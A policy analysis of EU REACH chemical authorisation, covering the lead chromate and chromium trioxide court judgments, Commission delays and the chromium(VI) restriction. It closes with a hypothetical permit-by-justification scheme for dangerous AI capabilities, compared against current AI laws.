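When the General Court annulled the lead chromate permit in March 2019, it expected DCC to have to stop selling the pigments. The Court of Justice later found that the annulment instead let DCC go on selling without a permit and without the permit's limits. Only a refusal could end the sales, and the Commission did not issue one until March 2022.

### Why the annulment did not stop sales

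The Commission had caused the misunderstanding by telling the General Court that annulling the permit would ban the pigments. It asked the court to keep the permit's effects in place if Sweden won. The court believed the prediction but rejected the request. It accepted that a ban might seriously harm DCC, but held that protecting people's health justified this (paragraph 112).

On appeal, the Commission admitted it had been wrong. The annulment cancelled the decision on DCC's application but not the application, which was pending again. Because DCC had applied on time, the transitional arrangement allowed it to sell the pigments until the Commission made a new decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed, and noted that its vice-president had already foreseen this result in an interim order of 21 November 2019 (paragraph 67).

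Under the transitional arrangement, the permit's caps on annual sales would not have applied. Painters and road-marking firms could also have returned to the two professional uses, which the permit had allowed only until 21 May 2019.

The permit was unlawful because the Commission had allowed too much too early, but without it the law would have allowed even more. The Court concluded that a plain annulment would increase the risk of serious and irreparable damage to health and the environment (paragraph 74). It therefore used a power under the EU treaties to keep the permit's effects in force until the Commission decided again.

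Sweden, Denmark and Finland had asked the Court not to keep the permit in effect. If they had won this point too, DCC could have sold unlimited amounts of pigment while it waited.

A company that applied after the latest application date would have to stop if a court annulled its permit outright. So the immediate effect of a successful challenge depends on when the company applied, not on how dangerous the use is.

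### The refusal

On 17 March 2022, almost thirteen months after the appeal judgment, the European Commission decided again and refused a permit for the four remaining uses. It rejected SEAC's conclusion that there were no suitable alternatives, found that DCC's data could not remove the doubts, and did not weigh the benefits against the risks.

The evidence cited was not new. In 2016 the Commission had responded to much the same doubts by granting a shorter permit. The judgments changed what the Commission had to do when an applicant failed to prove its case.

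The refusal took effect on the day the company, by then renamed DCL Corporation, received it. It replaced the effects of the 2016 permit and gave the company no time to wind down its sales.

| Date | Event | Time since the sunset date |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2015 | Sunset date; sales continue under the transitional arrangement | – |
| 7 September 2016 | Commission grants the permit | 1 year 3 months |
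| 7 March 2019 | General Court annuls it | 3 years 9 months |
| 21 May 2019 | End date in the permit for the two professional uses | 4 years |
| 25 February 2021 | Court of Justice confirms the annulment but keeps the permit's effects | 5 years 9 months |
| 17 March 2022 | Commission refuses the other four uses | 6 years 9 months |
| 21 May 2022 | End date in the permit for those four uses | 7 years |

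The refusal that followed Sweden's victory came 65 days before the seven-year permit for the four uses would have ended anyway. Its effect was slightly larger than this suggests, because a holder that files a review report in time can continue past the end date, and the refusal ruled that out.

A better way to estimate the cost of the mistake is to compare what happened with a refusal in September 2016, which would have stopped sales five and a half years earlier. On ECHA's estimate of €0.2 million a year, the health risk over that time comes to only about €1.1 million. Paint makers who had already switched to alternatives may have lost more than that from the delay.

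### A larger permit with the same fault

While its appeal was pending, the Commission granted a much larger permit with a similar condition, this time for chromium trioxide. Platers use this chromium(VI) compound, which had a sunset date of 21 September 2017.

The chemicals company Lanxess and several others had applied in 2015, on behalf of their customers, for a permit covering six broad categories of use. The European Parliament objected to the draft permit in March 2019, less than three weeks after the General Court's lead chromate judgment. It argued that the application had serious gaps, and that the Commission could not fill them by asking for the missing information later. The Commission dropped one category, chrome plating with a decorative character, and permitted the other five on 18 December 2020.

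For three of the categories, the permit applied only where the customer needed at least one "key functionality" of chromium trioxide. The permit listed six functionalities for functional chrome plating, including hardness and resistance to wear. It listed twelve for surface treatment of aircraft and spacecraft, and sixteen for surface treatment in other industries such as construction and car making. Customers had to tell ECHA which functionality they needed and why.

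Parliament sued on 5 March 2021, eight days after the Commission lost its lead chromate appeal. Parliament challenged the parts of the permit that covered the three categories and mixing the chemical for them. The Court of Justice annulled those parts on 20 April 2023 in *Parliament v Commission* (case C-144/21). According to a commentary in MRF's *Parlamentet mod Kommissionen* (2023), a Danish report of the case, Parliament used legal arguments to get roughly the result its political objection had failed to achieve.

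### Exposure data from 23 companies

The applicants estimated that functional chrome plating took place at 1,590 sites in the EU. Their figures for workers' exposure came from 23 companies in seven countries, less than 2% of the total. For the other two categories, with an estimated 374 and 515 sites, they used data from 11 companies, mostly in western Europe.

A small sample can still be enough if it represents the rest, but plating shops differ in layout, ventilation, degree of automation and the size of the parts they treat. RAC had complained that the applicants did not clearly link their measurements to these conditions, so nobody could tell whether a shop without measurements resembled one that had them. The Court concluded that the data were not representative (paragraph 66).

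The Commission replied that it could hardly expect measurements from more than 1,500 sites, some of which the applicants might not know about. The Court accepted that an upstream application would lose its advantage if the applicant had to supply data for every site. But it held that the burden of proof cannot depend on the number of sites (paragraph 76), because an applicant could then make its task easier by asking for a broader permit.

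The Commission also pointed out that the applicants' exposure figure, 2 µg/m³, was only a fifth of the EU's legal limit at the time. RAC had expressly declined to endorse that figure as safe because some of the available measurements were higher. In any case, the Court said, an applicant must still assess the risk properly even if exposure stays below a workplace limit (paragraph 79).

ECHA, which supported the Commission, had a better argument. SEAC had used a worst-case estimate of the health risk and counted only the avoided cost of job losses as a benefit, and the benefits were still clearly larger. The ratio of 18 to 1 for chromium(VI) in ECHA's 2021 review also leaves room for a large error in the risk estimate. The Court did not answer this argument directly. It held that the risk assessment was too incomplete for the Commission to conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks, and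 did not say that they were smaller.

### "Hardness" without a number

SEAC had recognised that, because the uses were so broad, some customers might already be able to switch to alternatives. It said the applicants would ideally have listed every application and component, but thought this hardly possible for such a wide range of products. It agreed that there were no suitable alternatives overall and took its doubts into account when it recommended a review period. The Commission accepted this conclusion and relied on the key functionalities to exclude the customers who could switch.

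The Court found that the functionalities could not do this, because a customer may need a hard surface and still be able to get one from another process. The permit also did not state how hard a surface had to be, or how long and under what conditions it had to resist corrosion (paragraph 117). Parliament had argued, and no one disputed, that the lists covered everything chromium trioxide does in these uses.

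Customers could therefore choose the level of performance they needed, and that choice determined whether an alternative existed (paragraph 122). A firm whose parts would work with a softer coating might still specify the hardness of chrome, which would rule out the softer one. The lead chromate permit had much the same fault.

In its defence, the Commission warned that a stricter rule, requiring each product to be examined separately, could mean thousands or even millions of assessments. It said ECHA could not handle that many, so the EU would have to list fewer substances, and companies might move to less regulated chemicals about which less is known.

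The Court answered that ECHA's capacity may limit how many substances the EU puts on Annex XIV, but not how carefully the authorities assess an application (paragraph 127). In practice, though, if each assessment takes more work and ECHA's staff does not grow, either the list grows more slowly or applicants wait longer for a decision, and many of them may use the substance while they wait.

### What happened when the year ran out

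The Court again kept the permit's effects in force, because the platers would otherwise have been free of its conditions. But it also found that the permit might expose workers to chromium trioxide where an alternative existed, so it set a limit of one year, ending on 20 April 2024 (paragraph 143).

The Commission missed the deadline. According to its questions and answers dated 2 May 2025, *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)*, the transitional arrangement has applied since 20 April 2024, so the companies covered by the original application may go on using chromium trioxide until there is a new decision. They no longer have to meet the permit's conditions, monitor exposure under it or notify ECHA of their use.

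The one-year limit thus put little pressure on the Commission or the companies, because the Commission faced no penalty for missing it and the companies could keep using the chemical without the duties attached to that right. Other laws still protect the workers, including the EU's workplace limit for chromium(VI). The Commission also noted that the authorisation holder in an earlier annulment case had voluntarily followed at least some of the authorisation's conditions.

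| | Lead chromates | Chromium trioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset date | 21 May 2015 | 21 September 2017 |
| Permit granted | 7 September 2016 | 18 December 2020 |
| Court of Justice's judgment | 25 February 2021 | 20 April 2023 |
| Permit's effects kept | Until the new decision | For one year at most |
| New decision on the application | Refusal on 17 March 2022 | None by 2 May 2025 |

The Court said that the Commission should have refused the application, and it expected a refusal to follow (paragraphs 138 and 139). But in May 2025 the Commission said only that it would reassess the application in light of the judgment and put a new draft to the member states.

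Two groups of companies, CTACSub2 and ADCR, had filed review reports to extend the original permit. These reports became void when the permit's effects ended, and the European Commission now treats them as new applications. New applications come after the latest application date, so they do not allow anyone to continue while they are pending. If the Commission refuses the 2015 application before deciding the new ones, the platers in these groups must stop until they get permits of their own. The Commission therefore has a strong reason to leave the old application undecided until it has dealt with the new ones.

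RAC and SEAC have adopted their final opinions on CTACSub2, one of the new applications, as APA Engineering reported. In March 2026 they adopted five more opinions on applications and agreed eleven draft opinions, according to CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026). ECHA is also preparing a chromium(VI) restriction, and Eurofins reported that RAC's deadline for it had moved from March to June 2026.

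The Commission has also been deciding on applications from individual firms. On 20 February 2026 it partly granted Qualipac Aurillac's application, allowing the firm to etch polypropylene with chromium trioxide (European Commission, 2026). Société Française de Galvanoplastie received a partial permit on 29 April, according to another Commission notice (European Commission, 2026). In February, CDX's *European Commission Updates REACH Authorisation Decisions List* (2026) noted that the list included refused or annulled chromium trioxide uses, but did not report a new decision on the uses in the original application that the Court had sent back.

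### What changed before the second judgment

According to ClientEarth, SEAC and the Commission put off changing their practice because they hoped to win the appeal, except for the new definition of "alternatives available in general" and the requests for substitution plans. The Commission still considered its practice lawful after it lost.

ClientEarth's *Need to act* (2021), the open letter it and ChemSec sent to Commissioner Breton a month after the appeal judgment, gives examples from December 2020 of the Commission repeating earlier practices. In a chromium(VI) permit for Cromomed, the Commission had asked for information that belonged in the application. In the permits for Lanxess and REACHLaw, it had left customers to work out which uses met the legal conditions. The Court's 2023 judgment confirmed the campaigners' criticism of the Lanxess permit. Breton signed the lead chromate refusal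 a year after receiving the letter, but a refusal in the case the Commission had lost is weak evidence of a wider change.

ECHA's internal papers were also out of date. In October 2021, ClientEarth found that a paper on the committees' common approach still recommended stricter conditions or a shorter review period when evidence was weak or missing. A new proposal for assessing review reports contained similar advice. ECHA had improved its template for opinions in September 2021, but the template did not define the different kinds of uncertainty or specify what should follow from each.

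ClientEarth also cited examples from SEAC's opinions. In the MOCA file, SEAC noted that an alternative had to match MOCA "in all aspects" because customers would not accept less. Doureca, another applicant for chromium trioxide, had tested an alternative coating that gave a matt finish and suited only small parts. SEAC counted the lack of a bright or satin finish against the coating. When SEAC reviewed Blue Cube's permit for trichloroethylene, it asked for consumer surveys to confirm that lower performance would harm customers, but the company using the solvent could not provide any.

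These opinions may comply with the Court's ban on a zero-loss rule, since some uses may tolerate no loss, but their evidence is weak. If a customer's statement is enough to show that no loss is acceptable, an applicant can get the same result as under a zero-loss rule without the Commission adopting one.

### What applicants must show now

The second judgment led to more detailed requirements. According to its 2025 answers, the European Commission now expects applicants to justify, with substantive evidence, both the function and the level of performance they need. They must also describe the use precisely enough to leave only negligible doubt about the alternatives. Phrases such as "various items" or "for demanding sectors" are too vague.

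An applicant may group products that need similar performance instead of analysing each one separately, as long as an inspector can tell which group a product belongs to. This partly addresses the Commission's warning about millions of assessments. The coating firm from the earlier example could group all its furnace flanges that reach 500°C, but it could not create a group called "heat-resistant parts" without giving a temperature.

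The Commission also tightened the rules on exposure. An applicant with no data for some sites must make clear that conditions there are sufficiently similar to those at the sites it measured. An applicant that says customers would reject an alternative needs robust evidence, including evidence that it tried to explain to them why the substance has to be replaced. ClientEarth had asked for much of this in 2021.

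The Commission then checked the applications still awaiting a decision and found that twelve did not meet the standard, mostly because they did not justify the function or level of performance. It asked the applicants for the missing information instead of refusing the applications, and it asked SEAC for additions to its opinions, which it hoped to discuss with the member states in October 2025.

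Giving applicants a second chance to complete the file is easier to defend than the practice the Court condemned, because the applicant must supply the evidence before it gets a permit. But ClientEarth and ChemSec argued in 2021 that a serious gap in the data is the applicant's failure and should lead to a refusal. An applicant who filed on time also loses very little, since it can use the substance while it completes the file.

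The Commission did not change existing permits, even where it had used the same approach as for Lanxess. Nobody had challenged them within the two-month time limit, so the law presumes them valid. The Commission could have reopened them, but it said they had expired, would soon expire or would come up for review, and that it would apply the judgment then.

The two judgments also did not limit how long an application may stay pending. In their 2021 letter, ClientEarth and ChemSec called such delays a "de facto" authorisation, citing the chemicals company DEZA. Its application for the plastic softener DEHP had by then been pending for six years despite large gaps in the data. DEZA withdrew the application on 17 March 2023, according to the European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026), so the Commission never had to decide whether the company had proved its case.

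## How the permit system has performed

Companies have stopped using some of the substances on the Authorisation List, probably partly because they would have had to justify further use. The scheme has worked less well for companies that did apply, because the Commission takes far longer to decide than the law allows and has refused very few applications. It now prefers restrictions, most notably for chromium(VI), which accounts for most of the applications.

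### The number and cost of applications

ECHA received about 230 applications for authorisation between 2021 and 2025, and nearly 90% of them concerned chromium(VI), according to *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*, a summary of ECHA's figures by the compliance consultancy CIRS Group. That is about 41 chromium(VI) applications a year, and about five a year for all other listed substances combined.

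CIRS Group attributes the severe backlog to downstream users who filed their own applications after a Court of Justice ruling, presumably the 2023 chromium trioxide judgment. The application in that case had let well over a thousand sites share the cost of one file.

If each of the 1,590 functional plating sites had to apply separately, at the average cost of about €200,000, they would pay about €318 million. The actual cost should be lower, because firms can apply in groups and reuse evidence. ECHA valued the continued use of chromium(VI) compounds at €8.3 billion a year, so even the full €318 million would be small by comparison. But a plating shop with an annual profit of €400,000 would spend half of it on its own application.

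Lower fees would not help such a shop much. The standard fee of just over €54,000 is roughly a quarter of the average cost, and the largest discount for small firms cuts the fee to about €5,400. The shop would still have to measure exposure and analyse the alternatives.

### How long decisions take

The Commission has three months to draft a decision after receiving the opinions of ECHA's committees. It took 14.5 months on average, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* of 27 June 2025. The Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions treat the public, called this systemic failure maladministration.

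The average covers only the Commission's stage. Before that, another 14.5 months can pass if the committees use all their time and the applicant comments on the draft opinions. An applicant can therefore wait 29 months before the member states vote, compared with 17.5 months if the Commission met its deadline. Discussions in the REACH Committee then add months or even years.

The Commission acknowledged the delays but said their main causes were beyond its control. It cited a "huge influx" of applications, disagreement among member states, and the work of applying the court judgments to every pending file. The influx surely lengthened the queue, but it cannot explain all the delays, because the lead chromate file waited a year and a half between the committees' opinions and the vote, long before the recent wave of chromium applications.

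The Ombudsman examined 12 application files and found that serious doubts about the evidence persisted, although the authorities could have settled them at the start. When an application arrives, RAC and SEAC check only whether "all the boxes have been ticked", as the Commission put it. The Ombudsman therefore suggested that the committees flag weak applications early so that the Commission could dismiss them promptly. Prompt dismissal would shorten the queue and end those applicants' right to keep using the substance while their files are pending.

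The Commission did not accept this recommendation. It did agree to publish fuller records of REACH Committee meetings, but did not respond to the suggestion that it review its internal procedures, under which two departments draft each decision together.

The Commission and the Ombudsman also disagreed about consulting member states before the draft is ready. The Commission wants to know whether a draft can win a qualified majority, because proposing one that fails would lose time. The Ombudsman replied that these consultations may add to the delay, and that they make it harder for the public to see which government is holding up a decision. A vote on a finished draft would at least record each government's position.

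### Whether listing a substance reduces its use

The best general study of the permit system is *Assessment of the Authorisation Process under REACH*, which Wirth, Reihlen and colleagues (2021) wrote for the German Environment Agency. They reviewed the literature and 20 cases, ten on how the authorities identified hazardous substances and ten on permit applications. They concluded that authorisation had generally achieved its aims and was a significant driver of phase-outs, but found it very difficult to quantify the effect on substitution.

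Companies had submitted few or no applications for 22 of the 54 substances then on the Authorisation List, which suggests that little non-exempt use of those 22 remained in the EU.

But the figure does not show how much use ended because of the listing. Some companies may have found it easy to switch, while others may have given up the substance earlier for commercial reasons or never used it much. AkzoNobel, for example, had removed lead compounds from its paints shortly before the Commission listed the lead chromates, so the ban cannot have been its only reason, though it may have acted partly because it expected the ban.

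Use in the EU can also fall without substitution. For example, the company that moved its cancer treatment production abroad no longer needed a permit for 1,2-dichloroethane. This would appear as a reduction in a study of EU sales, although the company might use just as much of the solvent abroad.

A count of substances also gives a rarely used chemical the same weight as chromium trioxide. If companies abandoned 22 minor substances and kept using the main ones, the count would look good while total tonnage barely changed. A better study would follow the tonnage of each substance before and after its listing and compare it with similar substances the Commission had not listed. It would also need to track imports and production outside the EU.

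Wirth and colleagues observed that companies had become more aware of SVHCs and tended to avoid them where possible, including those only on the Candidate List. If so, part of the benefit comes before anyone applies for a permit, when customers ask for safer products and manufacturers choose what to put in new ones. The prospect of a ban probably makes customers' requests more persuasive.

The evidence about permit holders is weaker. The German study examined ten applications, all closed files and mostly about risks to workers, so it provides less evidence about consumers and the environment. The files also cannot show what the holders did in the years after the decision. DCC let two of its uses lapse when it would have had to file for a review, which suggests that an end date can stop a use even after a lenient decision. But two large groups of chromium users asked to extend their permits,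 so several years of warning had not been enough for them to switch.

ECHA reported "steady progress" in registering, classifying and managing chemicals from 2021 to 2025, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Five years on* (2026). ECHA helps to run the system it was assessing, and its finding covers far more than authorisation.

The permit system has had mixed results on its other aim, controlling risk. Firms have to examine their working conditions to apply, and many plating shops have fairly low exposure, though the EU's workplace limit also helps. But the firms covered by the old chromium trioxide application have not been bound by permit conditions since April 2024.

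### Why the Commission refused so few applications

Campaigners counted 185 permits and no refusals by March 2019. This may be because the authorities were too lenient, or because companies with weak cases decided not to spend €200,000 on an application they would probably lose.

The second explanation, that companies with alternatives switched instead of applying, is plausible, and the 22 substances with few or no applications support it. If the scheme persuaded every company with an alternative to switch, it would receive only strong applications and have no reason to refuse any. The refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how the scheme affected companies that never applied.

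However, the deterrent would have to be extremely effective to explain the whole record. Suppose that 5% of applicants failed to meet the legal conditions. The chance that a group of 185 would contain no such applicant is:

0.95¹⁸⁵ ≈ 0.00008

If 5% of applications were weak enough to refuse, the chance of finding none among 185 would be about 1 in 13,000. If only 1% were weak, the chance would be about 16%. These figures assume that the cases are independent, which is not quite true because some applicants shared evidence. Even so, a careful authority would probably have found something to refuse unless almost every weak applicant had stayed away.

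At least one had not, because DCC got its lead chromate permit in this period. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it "no longer" uses permit conditions to repair shortcomings that "should have instead led to a refusal". The Commission denied that it had been lenient, but "no longer" is hard to explain unless the Commission had previously granted permits that it should have refused.

ECHA's committees are part of the explanation. The Commission said that almost all their opinions had been favourable and that it feared lawsuits if it refused an applicant after a favourable opinion. The Ombudsman answered that the Commission is not bound by the committees' conclusions and must consider the uncertainties they report. The courts had also annulled permits that followed favourable opinions, so following the committees carried legal risk too.

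A refused applicant is more likely to sue than anyone harmed by a permit. The applicant has money at stake and can challenge the decision directly, which an environmental group normally cannot. A cautious official therefore has a reason to prefer a permit with conditions over a refusal, even when judging the evidence fairly.

The record has since changed a little. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission named seven cases in which it had proposed a refusal:

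| Substance | Applicant | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium dichromate | Gruppo Colle | Refusal proposed |
| Sodium dichromate | Ormezzano | Refusal proposed |
| Coal tar pitch | DEZA | Refusal proposed |
| Coal tar pitch | Bilbaina | Refusal proposed |
| Lead chromates | DCC Maastricht | Refused in 2022 |
| MOCA | REACHLaw | Applicant withdrew |
| DEHP | DEZA | Applicant withdrew |

Some cases on the list are among the weakest when judged by other evidence. Gruppo Colle had omitted the most relevant alternative from an earlier application, and for coal tar pitch ECHA had estimated a benefit of only about €14 per kilogram of persistent pollutants released.

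The two withdrawals show that a count of formal refusals understates how often the Commission opposes an application. An applicant who expects a refusal can withdraw, and the case then drops out of the statistics. By the time DEZA withdrew, it had been allowed to use DEHP for years while its application was pending, so it lost less than it would have from an early refusal.

Partial decisions make the count even less clear. On 4 February 2026 the European Commission granted only part of an application to use chromium trioxide, and it made similar decisions that spring. These decisions suggest that the Commission now separates justified uses from the rest more often, as the courts required.

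### Why the Commission turned to a restriction on chromium(VI)

In September 2023, five months after losing the chromium trioxide case, the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction on chromium trioxide and the acids it forms. *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal* (Szombathy, 2026) reports ECHA's explanation that authorisation "was not considered as the most appropriate regulatory measure to control the risks".

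In a fuller explanation to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that authorisation had proved too burdensome for substances used widely in many industries, and that neither it nor ECHA had the capacity to handle so many applications. The Court had ruled in 2023 that a lack of capacity does not excuse a superficial assessment, so the Commission could either assess each application properly or stop requiring applications.

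In April 2024, the European Commission expanded its request, asking ECHA to cover the other chromium(VI) substances on the Authorisation List except the lead chromates. It also asked ECHA to look into barium chromate, which was not on the list, because companies might otherwise have switched to it and exposed their workers to much the same hazard.

### What the restriction would require

ECHA's proposal, submitted in April 2025, would ban the substances except in six categories of use, including plating on metal and plastic, mixing, other surface treatments and primers. Companies in those categories could continue using them if they kept within limits on workers' exposure and on emissions to air and water.

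ECHA compared three options of increasing strictness. CIRS Group's *ECHA Proposes Restriction on Hexavalent Chromium (Cr) Substances* gives the range of limits, and RAC's earlier estimate of 4 extra deaths per 1,000 workers for each microgram shows what they would mean over a 40-year working life:

| Chromium(VI) in workplace air | Added risk of fatal lung cancer | Place in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
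| 5 µg/m³ | 20 in 1,000 | Highest limit in option 1 |
| 1 µg/m³ | 4 in 1,000 | Lowest limit in option 1 |
| 0.1 µg/m³ | 0.4 in 1,000 | Lowest limit in any option |

The highest limit in option 1 equals the EU's existing workplace limit, so for some uses this option would give workers no extra protection. The option would still cap emissions, at 2.5 kg of chromium(VI) a year to air and 15 kg to water. The lowest caps ECHA considered were a hundred times smaller.

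About 90% of companies already met the limits in option 1, according to Sagentia's *ECHA publishes its proposals for the restriction of chromium (VI) substances*. About 62% met option 2's limits for workers, and about half met its limits for emissions. Option 1 would therefore mostly affect the worst plants, while option 2 would require about half the industry to cut its emissions. ECHA did not recommend option 3.

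RAC and SEAC both supported a restriction in their final opinions, which ECHA published in December 2026. RAC wanted stricter conditions than ECHA had proposed, because there is too little evidence that any exposure is harmless. SEAC considered options 1 and 2 proportionate if companies had enough time to adapt. It thought option 2 struck the best balance and that anything stricter was unlikely to be proportionate. The committees differed because SEAC is responsible for considering costs. If every reduction in exposure prevents some cancers, cost is the only reason to stop at a particular limit.

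In August 2026 the space industry association Eurospace (2026) supported replacing authorisation with a more predictable system but warned that the plan's proposed limits could be prohibitive and disrupt supply chains.

A restriction of this kind would serve authorisation's aim of controlling risk better than its aim of replacing hazardous substances. It would set the same limits for every plater, including those who now work without permit conditions. But a company within the limits would not have to show that it has no alternative. The firm that plates door handles could keep using chromium(VI) even if a safer coating worked just as well, as long as its air was clean enough. It would switch only if complying with the limits cost more than the safer coating.

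A restriction also takes a long time. More than three years passed between the Commission's request and the final opinions. The Commission and the member states still have to decide, and ECHA proposed an 18-month transition period after that.

Inspectors must also enforce the general limits. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) reports that 16% of the restricted substances examined in 2,603 checks across 29 countries did not comply with the rules. The checks were targeted, so the rate for all products may be lower.

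### What became of the REACH revision

The Commission had intended to write its preference for restrictions into the law. In May 2025 its vice-president Stéphane Séjourné promised "fewer individual authorisations and more global restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by “speeding up procedures”*. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version of the proposal that September, as the National Law Review reported.

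When the Commission gave up the revision in April 2026, it said that companies needed legal certainty. According to the Council's paper, the chemical industry was also struggling with high energy costs and foreign competition, and reopening the law would create prolonged uncertainty. The Commission now plans to simplify REACH by amending its annexes, which it can do with the member states and without a full legislative procedure. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it was still unclear which amendments the Commission would pursue. The environmental and health groups EEB and HEAL (2026) asked for other measures to fill the gap left by the abandoned reform.

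The two routes to a permit and the time limits are in the articles of REACH, so amending the annexes cannot change them. But because the lists of substances subject to authorisation and restriction are annexes, the Commission can still do much of what Séjourné promised by restricting more substances and adding fewer to the Authorisation List.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had already become more cautious about adding substances to the list. The Ombudsman objected that the Commission should not avoid listing substances for administrative convenience. Caution about listing matters because much of the evidence for substitution concerns companies that gave up a listed substance without applying for a permit.

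### The essential use concept

The abandoned revision was also the obvious place to introduce a different test for hazardous chemicals, which the Commission set out in a communication of April 2024. Under this test, using one of the most harmful substances is essential for society only if there are no acceptable alternatives and the use is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. The idea comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its parties used a similar test to temporarily allow ozone-depleting gases in asthma inhalers.

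The second condition resembles the present requirement that no suitable alternative exists. The difference is that an alternative is acceptable if it is safer and performs well enough for society, even if the applicant or its customers would prefer something better. For example, a slightly duller yellow paint for cranes would probably be acceptable if people still noticed the cranes.

The first condition would change the outcome of more cases. Under the socio-economic route, the door handle firm can obtain a permit if it has no alternative, because its closure would cost far more than the expected harm. Under the essential use test, the question would be whether society needs shiny door handles, and the firm's profits and jobs would not count. The Commission could refuse the permit without deciding whether the firm would close. A manufacturer of diagnostic test kits would have a much better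 case, whatever its profits.

But the test would create its own disputes. A tap maker might argue that a smooth chrome surface is easier to disinfect and therefore necessary for health. A plating shop that coats both taps and surgical instruments might not survive on the instruments alone. Someone would also have to decide which everyday products are critical for the functioning of society, which economists cannot settle with a survey.

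A communication is not law, so the Commission cannot simply apply the new test to permits. It can consider the importance of a use when it weighs benefits against risks, but it still has to grant a permit to an applicant who meets both conditions of the socio-economic route, even for a less important use such as door handles.

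## What a permit by justification for a dangerous AI capability would contain

The EU and several US states now regulate the most capable AI models, but none of the main rules requires a developer to show, before releasing a model, that anyone needs it. An EU rule on police use of facial recognition is the closest thing in AI law to a permit by justification.

### What current AI rules require

The EU's AI Act prohibits the police from using real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. It makes exceptions for a few purposes, including finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. According to the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or an independent authority must then authorise the use. In an emergency, the police may start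 at once but must request authorisation within 24 hours, according to the online guide *Prohibited AI Practices*.

Each use must be necessary and proportionate, with limits on its time, place and targets. The police must also consider how much harm would result from not using the system, which is close to REACH's non-use scenario. The necessity test covers alternatives to some extent, because scanning every face in a station would hardly be necessary if officers could find a missing child just as quickly from phone records.

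The Act is much less strict about general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks but need no permit to release a model. The European Commission calls the 2025 Code of Practice a voluntary tool for complying with these duties. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign it commit to setting their own criteria for acceptable risk and then deciding whether to proceed. This resembles REACH's adequate control route, except that no authority has to agree with the company before the release.

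California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure. Its main section, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise its risk assessments in a report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model. The report can therefore appear on release day, when it is too late for anyone to object. A California State Assembly analysis called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

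New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar reports. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a permit, but the statement only has to give the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

Illinois's SB 315 imposes the same requirement from 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's requirements for their safety frameworks. The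 auditor could therefore find full compliance without considering whether anyone needed the model.

Developers' own safety frameworks also concentrate on risk. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for these frameworks, based mainly on the EU Code. In the template's risk assessment, the developer identifies and analyses the risks, then determines whether they are acceptable.

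| Rule | Approval in advance | Proof of benefit | Proof that nothing safer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: live biometric identification by police | Yes, except in emergencies | Yes, for a listed purpose | Partly, through the necessity test |
| AI Act and Code: models with systemic risk | No, the provider decides | No | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No, but a disclosure statement is required | No | No |
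| Illinois SB 315 | No, but a disclosure statement is required | No | No |
| Developers' frameworks on METR's template | No, the developer decides | Not a step in the risk assessment | Not a step in the risk assessment |

### What to list, and who lists it

The permit below is hypothetical. It follows the steps of REACH and borrows some definitions from current AI rules.

The AI company Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports giving the government the power to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair statutory process. This proposal is narrower than a permit by justification because a developer could release a safe model whether or not anyone needed it. Under a permit by justification, the government would also consider need, unless the developer could show adequate control of the risk.

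The list could name models, capabilities or uses. A list of models would soon be out of date. Anthropic produced four versions of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills, in 2026 alone, whereas more than three years passed between the listing of the lead chromates and their sunset date.

The three state laws cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, rather than naming specific models. A developer can calculate this figure in advance, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. The laws would not cover a model that was trained with fewer operations but had the same hacking ability as a covered one.

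A rule that lists uses works for police cameras because the police themselves apply for permission. A criminal who wants to break into a bank's computers won't apply, so a rule on hacking has to cover the developer that supplies the capability.

The illustration therefore lists capabilities, which is the closest match to how REACH lists substances for their own properties. The state laws already contain some of the wording, because they define catastrophic risk partly by what a model might do, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. The capability in the illustration is finding and exploiting serious flaws in widely used software, at the level of a skilled professional and with little human help.

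Evaluators would measure this capability with the model's safeguards switched off. Under REACH, a substance counts as a carcinogen even if every worker wears a mask, and the mask matters only when the company applies for a permit. Similarly, a developer could not keep a model off the list by adding a filter that refuses dangerous requests. It would present the filter in its permit application as a way of controlling the risk.

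Under the Code and the state laws, developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the illustration, a technical agency proposes the capability, the test and the pass mark, and the government decides after the public comments. The agency could do this before any model reaches the threshold, which would be an advantage over REACH, where authorities usually deal with substances that companies already sell. But the agency would have to write a test for a capability it had not yet seen.

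### Who applies, and for which use

A developer can test its model and safeguards but, like DCC with its pigments, may know little about why each customer needs the product. A bank knows which software it wants to check, but it cannot thoroughly test a model that it only accesses over the internet.

The application in the illustration therefore has two parts. The developer documents the capability, safeguards and monitoring once. Each organisation that wants the listed capability then explains how it will use it and why a safer tool would not be enough. For a release to the general public, the developer has to make the whole case itself, since it cannot collect explanations from millions of people.

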